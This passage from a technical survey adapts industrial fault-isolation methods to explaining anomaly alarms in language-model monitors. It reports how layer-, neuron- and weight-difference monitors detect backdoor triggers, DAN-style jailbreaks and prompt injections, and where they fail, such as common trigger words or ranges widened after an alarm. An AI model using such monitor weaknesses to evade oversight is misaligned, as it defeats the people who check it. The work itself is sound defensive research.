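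Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2020) describe the general version of this problem in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation*. LASSO finds the right variables only if the irrelevant variables aren't too closely tied to the relevant ones, a requirement called the irrepresentable condition. Highly correlated process data violate this condition. The researchers state that methods of this type can't fully overcome smearing.

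Their simulation has 15 variables in four blocks, and the variables within each block are nearly exact mixtures of one or two source variables. They trained a PCA model with five components on 700 normal samples, then lowered variable 7 by 1.5. Reconstruction gave high contributions to variable 7 and to variables 1, 2, 6 and 10, the other members of its block. LASSO removed most of this smearing but still gave variable 10 a contribution too large to ignore.

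In a second test, variables 2, 3 and 15 were multiplied by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. All the methods below found these three variables but differed in which normal variables they also flagged.

| Method | Normal variables implicated |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1, 10, 11 |
| LASSO | 1, 11 |
| LASSO, told that variable 1 is normal | 11 |
| Group LASSO | 1, 6, 7, 10, 11 |
| Sparse group LASSO | None |
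| Tree-structured LASSO | None |

The result in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the hint concerned one of the two variables that LASSO had got wrong. Each result also used 200 faulty samples, whereas an operator may have to explain an alarm about a single prompt. The comparison relies on reading plots, and the researchers call for objective, quantitative measures in future work.

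Another version of LASSO, designed for large numbers of variables, adjusts the penalty for each variable. Ebrahimi, Ranjan and Paynabar (2018), in *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems*, assume that a fault shifts the means of a few variables and leaves their covariance unchanged. They first estimate each variable's shift without a penalty, then penalize variables with small estimated shifts more heavily. They choose the overall strength of the penalty with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances how well a model fits against how many variables it uses, so they don't need labelled faults.

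When the method keeps all the components, the first estimate for each variable is its deviation from its mean, so the adaptive penalty on a variable at its mean is unlimited. This would correct the three-sensor example by preventing the method from selecting the healthy sensor. But it would also prevent the method from selecting B at (2, 0), which is the same failure that comes from inspecting variables one at a time.

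Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest that a correct diagnosis becomes more likely as the number of variables grows. This seems too optimistic, because the theorem they cite applies when the number of unknowns is fixed and the number of observations grows. Here, each added variable is also another unknown.

### Adding what is known about the structure

The last three rows of the table use information about which variables belong together. Group LASSO replaces the penalty on individual adjustments with one on whole blocks:

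λ(√p₁ ‖f₁‖ + √p₂ ‖f₂‖ + … )

Here pₖ is the number of variables in block k, and ‖fₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared adjustments in that block. This penalty sets whole blocks to zero but doesn't remove individual variables from the blocks it keeps, which is why the method implicated five normal variables in the test. Sparse group LASSO adds the ordinary penalty back, so it narrows the fault to a few blocks and then to a few variables within them. The tree-structured version does the same with blocks nested inside larger blocks.

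Chen, Zeng and colleagues tried the methods on real data from a coal pulverizer, a machine that grinds and dries coal before a power station burns it. The data had 46 measurements in seven natural blocks. The temperature of the powdered coal at the outlet had dropped, so the control system reduced the flow of cold air, and the pulverizer's workload then fell.

Reconstruction flagged so many measurements that the source was hard to find. LASSO reduced the list to 13, but these included three coal-feed readings that the researchers treat as normal, and it missed the cold-air controls. Group LASSO found the three affected blocks but not which measurements in them had changed. The tree-structured version selected 12 measurements: seven outlet temperatures, two cold-air controls and three oil temperatures in the grinder. In a sample-by-sample analysis, it flagged the outlet temperatures about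 100 samples before the others, which agreed with what the operators later found.

An engineer can derive such a tree from a plant diagram, but a language model has no equivalent diagram for its SAE features. An operator could build a tree by clustering features that tend to fire together in trusted examples. The method's advantage depends on whether faults inside a model follow these clusters, which is an open question.

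### Naming a group instead of a variable

If two variables are too closely correlated for the data to separate them, an alarm can report them as a unit. Alcala-Perez computed contributions for blocks of sensors on a polyester film process. Centofanti, Lepore and Palumbo (2025), in *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, monitor spot welding in car manufacturing and treat each measured curve as one variable, so their contribution plot identifies whole curves rather than individual readings.

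The formula for adjusting a set of variables gives a group's contribution directly. On normal inputs, adjusting a group of p variables lowers the squared Mahalanobis distance by p on average. Larger groups therefore tend to have larger contributions, so the operator must compare each group's contribution with what is usual for its size. Smearing between groups is small if nearly all the strong correlations are within groups.

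At (2, 0) and at (1.5, −1.5), the group {A, B} accounts for the whole score. This correctly describes what the detector measured, a break in the usual relationship between A and B. If A represents dangerous requests and B represents the model's preparation to refuse, an operator could probably act on that description without knowing which feature was at fault.

Grouping variables makes the explanation less precise, and the grouping itself can be wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that hierarchical contribution plots, which show the contributions of blocks first and individual variables second, perform poorly if the initial partition is incorrect. In a language model, two features might always fire together on trusted text but affect the model's behaviour differently. Reporting them as a unit would hide that difference on inputs where they don't fire together.

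### Asking whose mechanism changed

A correlation of 0.9 between A and B doesn't show whether A influences B, B influences A, or something else drives both. Causal root-cause analysis adds this information in a graph, with an arrow to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. It then compares each variable with the value its parents would normally produce. A root cause is a variable that departs from that value.

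For (2, 0), the direction of the arrow resolves the question that the three engineering formulas did not. If A influences B, A has no parents and is two standard deviations high, which adds 2² = 4 to the score. B is 0 when its expected value is 1.8, which adds 1.8²/0.19, or 17.1. If B influences A, B is at its expected value, and A is 4.6 conditional standard deviations too high.

| Direction of influence | A's share | B's share | Likely root cause |
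|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4.0 | 17.1 | B |
| B → A | 21.1 | 0 | A |

Both divisions add up to the squared Mahalanobis distance of 21.1, with no cross-terms and no negative shares, but they require a correct graph.

A causal graph is hard to build for a language model when the monitor reads all its features at the same layer and token. Those features don't influence one another, because the model computes them all from earlier activations, so their correlations come from shared causes that the monitor may not measure. Reading several layers makes the graph easier to build, because earlier layers influence later ones and never the reverse within a single token's computation. The architecture therefore fixes the direction of every arrow, an advantage that plant engineers seldom have.

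Even with a graph, a full analysis needs more information and a lot of computation. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) discusses a framework that assigns each variable a Shapley value for its part in making a target variable extreme. The framework needs equations for how each variable depends on its parents, and it averages over every order in which the variables could return to normal. The equations must also hold at extreme values, where there are few data to fit them. Okati and colleagues avoid most of these requirements by assuming that one root cause dominates.

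Their simplest method needs no graph. It gives each variable an anomaly score, which is minus the logarithm of the chance of a value at least as extreme, and selects the variable with the highest score. In the final version of the paper, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) justify this for a single anomalous sample with a single root cause, assuming that the graph is a polytree, where at most one route connects any two variables if the direction of the arrows is ignored. They prove that, under these conditions, an anomaly with a small score is unlikely to have caused one with a larger score. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) supports the same principle with a more general argument that weak outliers can't cause strong ones.

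This gives a narrow causal justification for inspecting one variable at a time. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes how the ranking fails when there is more than one root cause. A strong fault in one variable can shift a normal downstream variable more than a mild fault shifts its own variable, so the normal variable ranks above a true root cause. The single-root-cause assumption rules this out. A polytree also describes a transformer poorly, because information can travel between two features by many routes.

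Scores estimated by counting are also capped at log k, where k is the number of reference examples, so all values beyond the range of the reference set tie. If an unfamiliar prompt pushes dozens of features beyond that range, the ranking can't separate them.

### Finding root causes without a graph

Schkoda and Janzing (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, allow several root causes and feedback loops. They assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and that the same weights apply during the anomaly except at the root causes. The procedure is short:

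1. Estimate the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ from normal samples.
2. Multiply it by the anomalous case, which gives ξ = Σ⁻¹x.
3. Score each variable by ξᵢ² divided by the ith diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹.
4. Set the score to zero for any variable that isn't unusual on its own.

The score in step 3 is the reconstruction-based contribution for the full Mahalanobis distance, although the researchers derive it from causal assumptions. They prove that when the fault is strong, only root causes and their parents have extreme scores. Smearing in this setting therefore runs from a faulty variable back to the variables that directly influence it.

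In their two-variable example, A influences B with a correlation of 0.9. If a fault raises A by 5, B rises to 4.5, and the scores are 4.75 for A and 0 for B. If a fault raises B alone by 5, the scores are 131.6 for B and 106.6 for A, its parent. Step 4 then removes A, which is still at its mean. Without feedback loops, this step leaves a single strong root cause by itself.

Step 4 fails if the root cause doesn't look unusual. At (2, 0), if A influences B and something has suppressed B, the procedure discards B because B is at its mean. The theorem avoids this by assuming the fault is strong enough to push B far below its normal range. An SAE feature can't fall below zero, so suppressing one may never meet that assumption. Two root causes can also cancel out. If one raises a variable by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, the variable looks normal.

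In simulations with 50 or 100 variables and up to four root causes, the procedure ranked the true root causes higher than methods that pick the most anomalous variable. An earlier method by Li and colleagues, which searches over orderings of the variables, was about as accurate on 50 variables without loops but less accurate in the other simulations. With 100 variables, their method took more than three hours on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the version of the procedure that inverts the covariance matrix directly.

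The test most relevant to language models, which have many features, used gene activity from 57 patients with inherited diseases. It had only 364 normal samples for 19,737 genes, which is more variables than the 16,384 features in Chen and colleagues' SAEs. Both Schkoda and Janzing's procedure and Li and colleagues' method clearly outperformed ranking genes by their own anomaly scores. On most of the other real datasets, the methods performed similarly. All of them performed poorly on a simulated dataset of discrete variables, so they may also perform poorly on SAE features that are exactly zero most of the time.

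A ranking of variables needs a cutoff, and Schkoda and Janzing adopt a rule by Wang and Ramdas that limits the share of selected variables that are wrongly blamed. In its original form, the rule selects the k highest-scoring variables if each scores at least n/(αk), where n is the number of variables and α is the average share of wrongly blamed variables that the operator will accept. Schkoda and Janzing's printed version omits n and would select nearly all of 16,384 features on a normal input. With n restored and α at 10 per cent, a feature selected on its own would need a score of 163,840, equivalent to about 405 standard deviations. The threshold is this high because the rule's guarantee holds for any distribution and any pattern of dependence.

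### Hidden causes and doubtful graphs

When an unmeasured variable influences several measured ones, Schkoda and Janzing's shortlist grows and can include any variable connected to the root cause through a chain of hidden influences. For a monitor that reads only one layer, the shortlist could include most of the features, since they all depend on earlier activations that the monitor doesn't record.

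*Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) handles hidden causes by learning a graph that leaves some relationships undecided. Where the data don't determine a variable's effect, the method calculates upper and lower bounds on it. But the method needs a dataset of anomalous cases, which an operator won't have when an anomaly first appears. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (Ikram and colleagues, 2025) shows that a partly known graph can be enough to find several root causes, with a number of statistical tests that grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

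An operator can also use the principle about weak and strong outliers to test a proposed graph, as *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) does. If the graph implies that weak outliers regularly caused strong ones, it is probably wrong. The tests control how often they reject a correct graph that has no loops, but passing them doesn't prove that a graph is right.

A correct graph can also show what kind of fault occurred. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes measurement errors from real changes in the process by giving every variable a true value and a measured value. A measurement error changes only the measured value, while a real change alters the true value and can spread downstream. Suppose X influences Y and Y influences Z. If the reading of Y fits neither X nor Z, one measurement error explains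 both mismatches, whereas explaining them by real changes would require two failures. The method selects the explanation with fewer failures.

Suhr and colleagues assume faults are rare and there are no hidden causes. The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they use an approximation. They also prove that the two kinds of fault cannot be told apart in a variable that influences no other variable, if both kinds produce similar values.

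A language model's activations can be recorded without sensor error, but an SAE represents them imperfectly. It may include a feature that later layers never use. If that feature has an unusual value while everything downstream is as expected, the anomaly may come from the SAE rather than the model.

### The remedies compared

The last column shows the computation and information each method needs. In their gene test, Schkoda and Janzing compared two of the table's remedies at that scale, the inverse-covariance method and ranking variables by their own anomaly scores.

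| Remedy | What it assumes | Several faults at once? | Thousands of variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect one variable at a time | Faulty variables move away from their own means | Yes | Yes, with a stricter limit to control false names |
| Reconstruct sets by search | Few faults compared with the number of discarded components | Yes | Only after shortening the list |
| Reconstruct in sequence | The largest contribution at each step belongs to a faulty variable | Sometimes | Yes |
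| Weighted reconstruction | A suitable filter setting | Yes | Unknown |
| LASSO | Few faults, and normal variables not too closely tied to faulty ones | Yes, but less reliable under strong correlation | Probably |
| Structured LASSO | Few faults, and correct groups or a correct tree | Yes | Probably, if the structure is available |
| Group contributions | Strongly correlated variables share a group | Yes, at the level of groups | Yes |
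| Rank by own anomaly score | One root cause and a polytree | No | Yes |
| Causal analysis with a graph | A correct graph and, for many methods, no hidden causes | Some methods | Only if someone can supply or learn the graph |
| Inverse-covariance root causes | Linear relationships that change only at the root causes, and a strong fault | Yes | Yes, on 19,737 genes |

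## Which parts of a model can an alarm name?

An alarm can name only the variables that its detector reads. In a chemical plant these are sensors, and an engineer knows what each one measures. In a language model, the detector can read several kinds of variable, from whole layers down to single SAE features. These kinds differ in how much an operator learns from the name and in how easily an alarm can name the wrong variable.

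| Unit | What an alarm might report | How the report can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layers 2 to 4 changed the residual stream unusually | Scores of different layers are correlated, and early changes affect later layers |
| Neuron | A neuron that promotes the name "John" fired far above its normal range | Some neurons have several jobs, and many can be out of range at once |
| Set of neurons | These 40 neurons were extreme on the same six prompts | Neurons that merely correlate with the important ones join the set |
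| Direction changed by fine-tuning | Activity along a direction that fine-tuning altered was at a record high | One trigger can set records along many directions |
| SAE feature | Features for two recognisable subjects were unusually strong | Several features can share one cause, and some causes have no feature |

### Layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor that scores every layer and then combines the scores. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

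1. Subtract the residual stream before each layer from the residual stream after it. The difference is what that layer added.
2. Measure how unusual the difference is with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. This gives each layer one score.
3. Convert the score to zₗ, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that layer's average on trusted prompts.
4. Combine the layers with a full Mahalanobis distance, D² = zᵀPz, where P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer scores.

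When D passes a threshold, the service withholds the model's answer. The researchers used 200 trusted prompts to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

Tests of the monitor covered all 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of backdoor trigger and two trained misbehaviours. The last column below shows which third of the network contained the best single layer in each model's 14 combinations.

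| Model | Triggered prompts missed | False-positive rate | Best layer: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 15.7% | 0 / 4 / 10 |

The miss rates for Llama and the larger Qwen each exclude one combination in which the monitor could barely distinguish clean prompts from triggered ones. Including these combinations raises the rates to 9.4 and 6.8 per cent.

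The same method caught between 92 and 100 per cent of "DAN" jailbreaks, which use a role-play template to get past a model's refusals. It caught between 62 and 100 per cent of softer role-play jailbreaks and jailbreaks that append an optimised string of characters. It flagged every prompt injection with a text instruction hidden in an email or a coding question. When the payload was code inside a coding question, detection ranged from 43 per cent on Llama to 100 per cent on the larger Qwen.

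False-positive rates were 13 to 22 per cent in the jailbreak tests and 13 to 19 per cent in the injection tests. At 15 per cent, a service with a million normal requests a day would withhold 150,000 legitimate answers. The trusted prompts also have to match the traffic, because a general set of instructions did not work as a reference for email or code.

Each kind of attack stood out most at a different depth. Jailbreaks were most unusual in layers 0 to 5, prompt injections in layers 9 to 25, and backdoors mostly in the later half of the network. If this pattern holds up, the layer where an input looks most unusual would give an operator a rough idea of the kind of attack. But Min and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the layer ranges overlap. On Llama, half of the backdoors stood out most in the middle third of the network, where injections also stand out.

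The depth pattern comes from scoring one layer at a time over many attacks, so smearing doesn't affect it. Explaining a single alarm is harder. D² has the same algebraic form as the scores that process engineers divide among sensors, with P as the matrix of weights, so the same three contribution formulas can divide it among layers. But all three are prone to smearing, so an abnormal layer can raise the contributions of normal layers whose scores usually rise and fall with its own.

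The researchers use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which probably reduces the share of the score assigned to normal layers. Two hundred prompts are too few to estimate the correlations between 28 to 48 layers reliably, so shrinkage blends the estimated covariance matrix with one that has no correlations. If the uncorrelated matrix had a weight of 20 per cent, a correlation of 0.9 between two layers would become 0.72. If only one of the two were abnormal, complete decomposition would then assign 15 per cent of the score to the normal one instead of 28 per cent.

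An alarm can also point to a later layer whose output really is unusual, but only because that layer is responding to a disturbance that began earlier. Whatever layer 3 adds to the residual stream, for example, becomes part of the input to every layer after it. Measuring what each layer adds, instead of the whole stream, removes what later layers carry forward but not their responses to it, which may be larger than the original disturbance. An operator looking for the origin might therefore learn more from the earliest clearly unusual layer than from the one with the largest contribution.

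Sometimes no layer looks unusual by itself. Min and colleagues chose the full Mahalanobis distance partly so that a small disturbance spread over several correlated layers would still raise D. Such an alarm can't be traced to a single layer. Even correctly identifying a layer still leaves thousands of numbers to search. The square of each layer's score can be divided exactly among the entries of the residual stream, but those entries rarely mean anything individually.

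### Do neurons have one job each?

A neuron is a more promising unit because it adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If that vector has a recognisable meaning, an alarm can report it. For years most researchers doubted that neurons had such meanings, mainly because of a hypothesis called superposition.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are neurons. This works when few features are active at once, because their small overlaps then seldom add up to much. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a tiny network to store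 400 features in 30 neurons. When many features were active together, the network stored 30 of them, one per neuron, and lost the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store four features in three neurons, or three in two.

Under superposition, one neuron helps represent several unrelated features. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An alarm that named this neuron would give the operator two unrelated leads. A neuron can also mix concepts without superposition, for instance if the network's features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons.

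In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped discover the circuit that first illustrated it, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, nothing later in the network used that combination. Cammarata also traces the messy final layers of the same image model to ordinary faults in its architecture. In a version with those faults corrected but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

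For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far the audit goes into weak activations. For example, one neuron fires most strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

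A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such descriptions on another Qwen model. Given only a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, which is also when their firing can be described most precisely. They accept that some neurons do have several meanings.

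Shone and Dunlap, who found that neurons seldom add two unrelated concepts at once, also show that a description of a neuron's inputs can miss the meaning of its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the residual stream in prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. An operator who read only that description would see two unrelated topics and miss the one meaning they share in the neuron's output. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let an operator compare names from different layers.

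So far, critics have disputed how simple this picture is more than whether individual neurons have meanings. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92 per cent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

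Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an operator couldn't read 286,000 labels, so a detector would still have to choose a few. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, so the need for a short list is a weaker reason to prefer SAEs than researchers once assumed.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability is supposed to help with novel behaviour in unexpected situations. This seems the more serious difficulty for anomaly alarms. Researchers write neuron descriptions from text on which the neuron usually fires, and an alarm sounds when the input or the activity is unusual. A description could be accurate on nearly all text and wrong on the prompt that set off the alarm.

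The late-2026 evidence best supports an alarm raised when a neuron with a well-tested description fires far above its normal range. It gives less support to an alarm about a slight shift across thousands of neurons, because researchers describe weak activations least well. Neurons are already useful for detecting known harms. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

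### Lists and sets of neurons

The simplest neuron alarm counts how many neurons are outside their normal ranges. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records each neuron's range on normal data, for example from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile, and uses the count as the anomaly score. The explanation is the list of neurons counted. The method checks each neuron separately, so one neuron's abnormal value can't put another neuron on the list. For the same reason, it can't detect a broken correlation between neurons that are each within range.

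The researchers tested the method on tables, images and sound, but not on language. Using 17,664 neurons from an image model, the method distinguished ordinary photographs from astronomy pictures and optical illusions with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for the best of three other detectors. However, its lists of neurons would be long, because about 0.2 per cent of normal readings fall outside such a range by construction. Even an ordinary image would put about 35 neurons on the list.

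Subset scanning tries to find the part of such a list that belongs together. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, start by converting every activation to a p-value, the approximate share of trusted activations at least as extreme:

p = (1 + number of reference values at least as high) / (1 + number of reference values)

This version looks for high values, and the researchers also scan for low ones. On normal text, about 5 per cent of p-values should be below 0.05. The method searches for a group of sentences and neurons in which far more of them are. If the group contains N p-values, of which Nα are below a level α, its score is

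|Nα − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α)), where the α under the root is multiplied by N

For example, five sentences and 20 neurons give 100 p-values. About five would fall below 0.05 by chance. If 40 do, the score is (40 − 5)/√4.75, or about 16.

The algorithm ranks the sentences by their share of low p-values and tests only groups from the top of the ranking, because trying every possible group would take far too long. It ranks neurons in the same way and improves the two selections until the score stops rising. A better group may still exist that these steps can't find.

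Rateike and colleagues tested the method on 800 statements about cities, 10 per cent of them false, using the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT. At layer 24, the method selected about 8 per cent of the statements. On average 69 per cent of those were false, although this varied widely between samples, and they included 42 per cent of all the false statements. A classifier trained on false statements about other topics found 75 per cent of the false statements about cities, but only 27 per cent of the statements it flagged were false. On BERT, an older and smaller model, neither method did much better than picking at random. These results only measure how well the method selected statements, so they don't establish that it selected the right neurons.

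Subset scanning loses most of its advantage when it has only one prompt to search. If all k selected neurons have p-values below α, the score is √(k(1 − α)/α), which increases with k. The best set at any α is therefore every neuron with a p-value below α, which an operator could also find by checking neurons one at a time. Subset scanning is more useful after several alarms, when it can find neurons that were extreme on the same prompts.

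Each neuron's p-value depends only on that neuron's activation, so a neuron can't enter the set just because another neuron is faulty. But it can enter if it is correlated with an important neuron and moved with it. The scoring formula treats the p-values as independent, so a block of 20 neurons that always fire together would count as 20 pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

### Directions that fine-tuning changed

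Many companies fine-tune a published base model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the difference to choose which directions in the activations to monitor, without the fine-tuning data.

For a weight matrix W, the change is ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple parts:

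ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. The parts are ordered by size, σ, from largest to smallest. The monitor uses the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, so a model with 32 layers has 1,280. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation so far. It raises an alarm when a new input falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

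After n − 1 normal inputs, the next normal input has a chance of about 1/n of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it sets any record, which is the false-positive rate, is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present. It flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations in eight of nine groups of models, and 67 per cent in the ninth. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were common in the normal traffic. False-positive rates were below 1 per cent throughout, far lower than those of the layer monitor. The method also flagged 36 to 95 per cent of questions on subjects that other models had been trained to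 forget.

An alarm identifies the direction that set the record. To label each direction, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the ten transcripts with the highest values along it and the ten with the lowest, and asked for a summary of at most ten words. One label described maths problems in which the assistant starts with "Understand the problem". Others were much less specific. About two-thirds of the labels for the model Qwen 2.5 7B contained the word "multilingual".

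Each direction has its own range, so there are no cross-terms. Directions from the same matrix are also at right angles, so one movement isn't counted twice within that matrix. Directions from different matrices can overlap, and a trigger that changes much of the model's processing can push many of them outside their ranges at once. Because the range widens after every alarm, a second use of the same trigger may not raise an alarm unless the operator restores the old limits.

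The directions describe only what fine-tuning changed most. If the base model already had the behaviour, the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights may have no direction for it.

### One cause, many SAE features

An SAE gives the most readable names, but it also gives more ways to split one cause among several names. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the SAE's dictionary as having far more directions than the activation has entries, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. With m directions in n dimensions, the overlap between one direction and all the others, measured as the sum of their squared cosines, is on average at least m/n − 1.

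Chen and colleagues used 16,384 features for activations with between 1,536 and 4,096 entries, depending on the model, so the limit is between 3 and 9.7. If something pushed the activation along one feature's direction and an operator projected the change onto every feature, the squared projections onto the other features would add up to three to ten times the squared projection onto the right one. An SAE avoids most of these spurious responses by setting weak ones to zero, but a feature whose direction is close to the right one may still be active.

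Overlap between features matters most when the cause of an alarm has no feature of its own. Suppose an unfamiliar property pushes the activation by one unit along a direction halfway between two features whose cosine is 0.6. The SAE can reproduce the push exactly by activating each feature at a strength of 0.56. The alarm then lists two familiar subjects that are not in the prompt.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Features for chemical names and safety warnings, for example, may usually be active together. With the full Mahalanobis distance, an unusual value in one then also raises the other's contribution to the score. Summing a separate term for each feature avoids this, but both features still appear on the list when both have unusual values.

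Feature splitting is the tendency of a larger dictionary to replace one general feature with several narrower ones. A small SAE might have a single feature for cars, while a larger one has features for sports cars, old cars and car parts. Similarly, when Cammarata trained an image model at different sizes, a neuron that covered many kinds of car in a small version was replaced by neurons for specific cars in larger ones. A concept can also occupy several dimensions without any error in the dictionary. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire found rabbits represented along a few dimensions of an image model, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

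Splitting a feature into several can change which feature an alarm names first. If a cause moves one feature by 4 standard deviations while an unrelated feature is 2 standard deviations high, a score that adds squared deviations gives them contributions of 16 and 4, so the right feature ranks first. If a larger dictionary spreads the same movement over four features, each moves by 1 standard deviation and contributes 1, so the unrelated feature ranks first. The cause's total contribution also falls from 16 to 4, so the case might no longer raise an alarm. A score that adds absolute deviations keeps that total at 4 after the split but still ranks the unrelated feature first.

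Grouping similar features before ranking them would help with splitting but make the explanation less precise. It wouldn't help with a cause that the dictionary leaves out. Every activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and the operator can measure the size of the error but can't look up its meaning. Nothing in training pushes an SAE to keep a feature for something that never appears in its training data. If that thing appears later, the SAE may reconstruct it as a misleading mixture of existing features, leave it in the error, or do some of both.

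### Feature names on unfamiliar images

Most tests of SAE-based detectors measure only whether the alarm was right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) also examines the features' names. Its detector, SAID, monitors image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

SAID uses a separate SAE for each of several layers, trained only on ImageNet pictures. For each class, such as a breed of dog, it averages the feature strengths at each layer. For a new image, it calculates the cosine similarity at each layer between the image's features and the average for the class the classifier predicts. It then averages these similarities over the layers and raises an alarm when the result is too low. On a vision transformer, SAID's mean AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of picture was 0.924, compared with 0.894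 for the best of seven other methods. On an older type of network, the difference was negligible, at 0.896 against 0.893.

The similarity at one layer is a sum with one term per feature:

cos(z, μ) = (z₁μ₁ + z₂μ₂ + … ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

Treating each term of the cosine similarity as that feature's contribution to the alarm can identify the wrong features, because the terms share a denominator. Suppose the class average has strengths of 3, 4 and 0 for three features, and a new image has strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Only the third feature is unusual, but its term is zero because its average is zero. Its strength of 5 increases ‖z‖, which reduces the other two terms from 0.36 and 0.64 to 0.25 and 0.45, and the similarity from 1 to 0.71. Reading the terms as contributions would attribute this drop to the two features that are exactly normal. Dividing by ‖z‖ can therefore cause smearing even without a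 covariance matrix.

Karmacharya and colleagues named the features by collecting the training images that activated each one most strongly and asking GPT-5.5 what the images had in common, with "white and brown dogs" as a sample answer. They then tested the labels on 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 200 of unfamiliar kinds and 200 with a changed style or quality. For each picture, GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of the most active features matched what was visible.

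The labels fitted the ordinary pictures more often than either kind of unusual picture, and the gap was wider in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues treat a low rate of agreement as a useful sign of unfamiliar input. But it also means that the labels are less accurate on the inputs that set off alarms, so they are less reliable for explaining those alarms. A mismatch could mean that the network has misperceived the picture, or that the label is too narrow because it comes entirely from ordinary pictures. The test can't distinguish between these two causes. The researchers add that a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one.

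The test also covered the most active features, which may not be the ones that lowered the similarity score. In the example above, an operator would find the unusual feature by how active it is, but not by its term in the sum.

### Are SAEs suited to anomaly detection?

Zhong and Raghunathan argue that an SAE can't have a feature for a backdoor unless a sizeable part of its training data contains the trigger, and an operator who fears an unknown backdoor has no such data. They cite a benchmark of methods for detecting a named concept, scored by F1, which combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. SAEs scored 0.702 when half of the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when only 1 per cent did.

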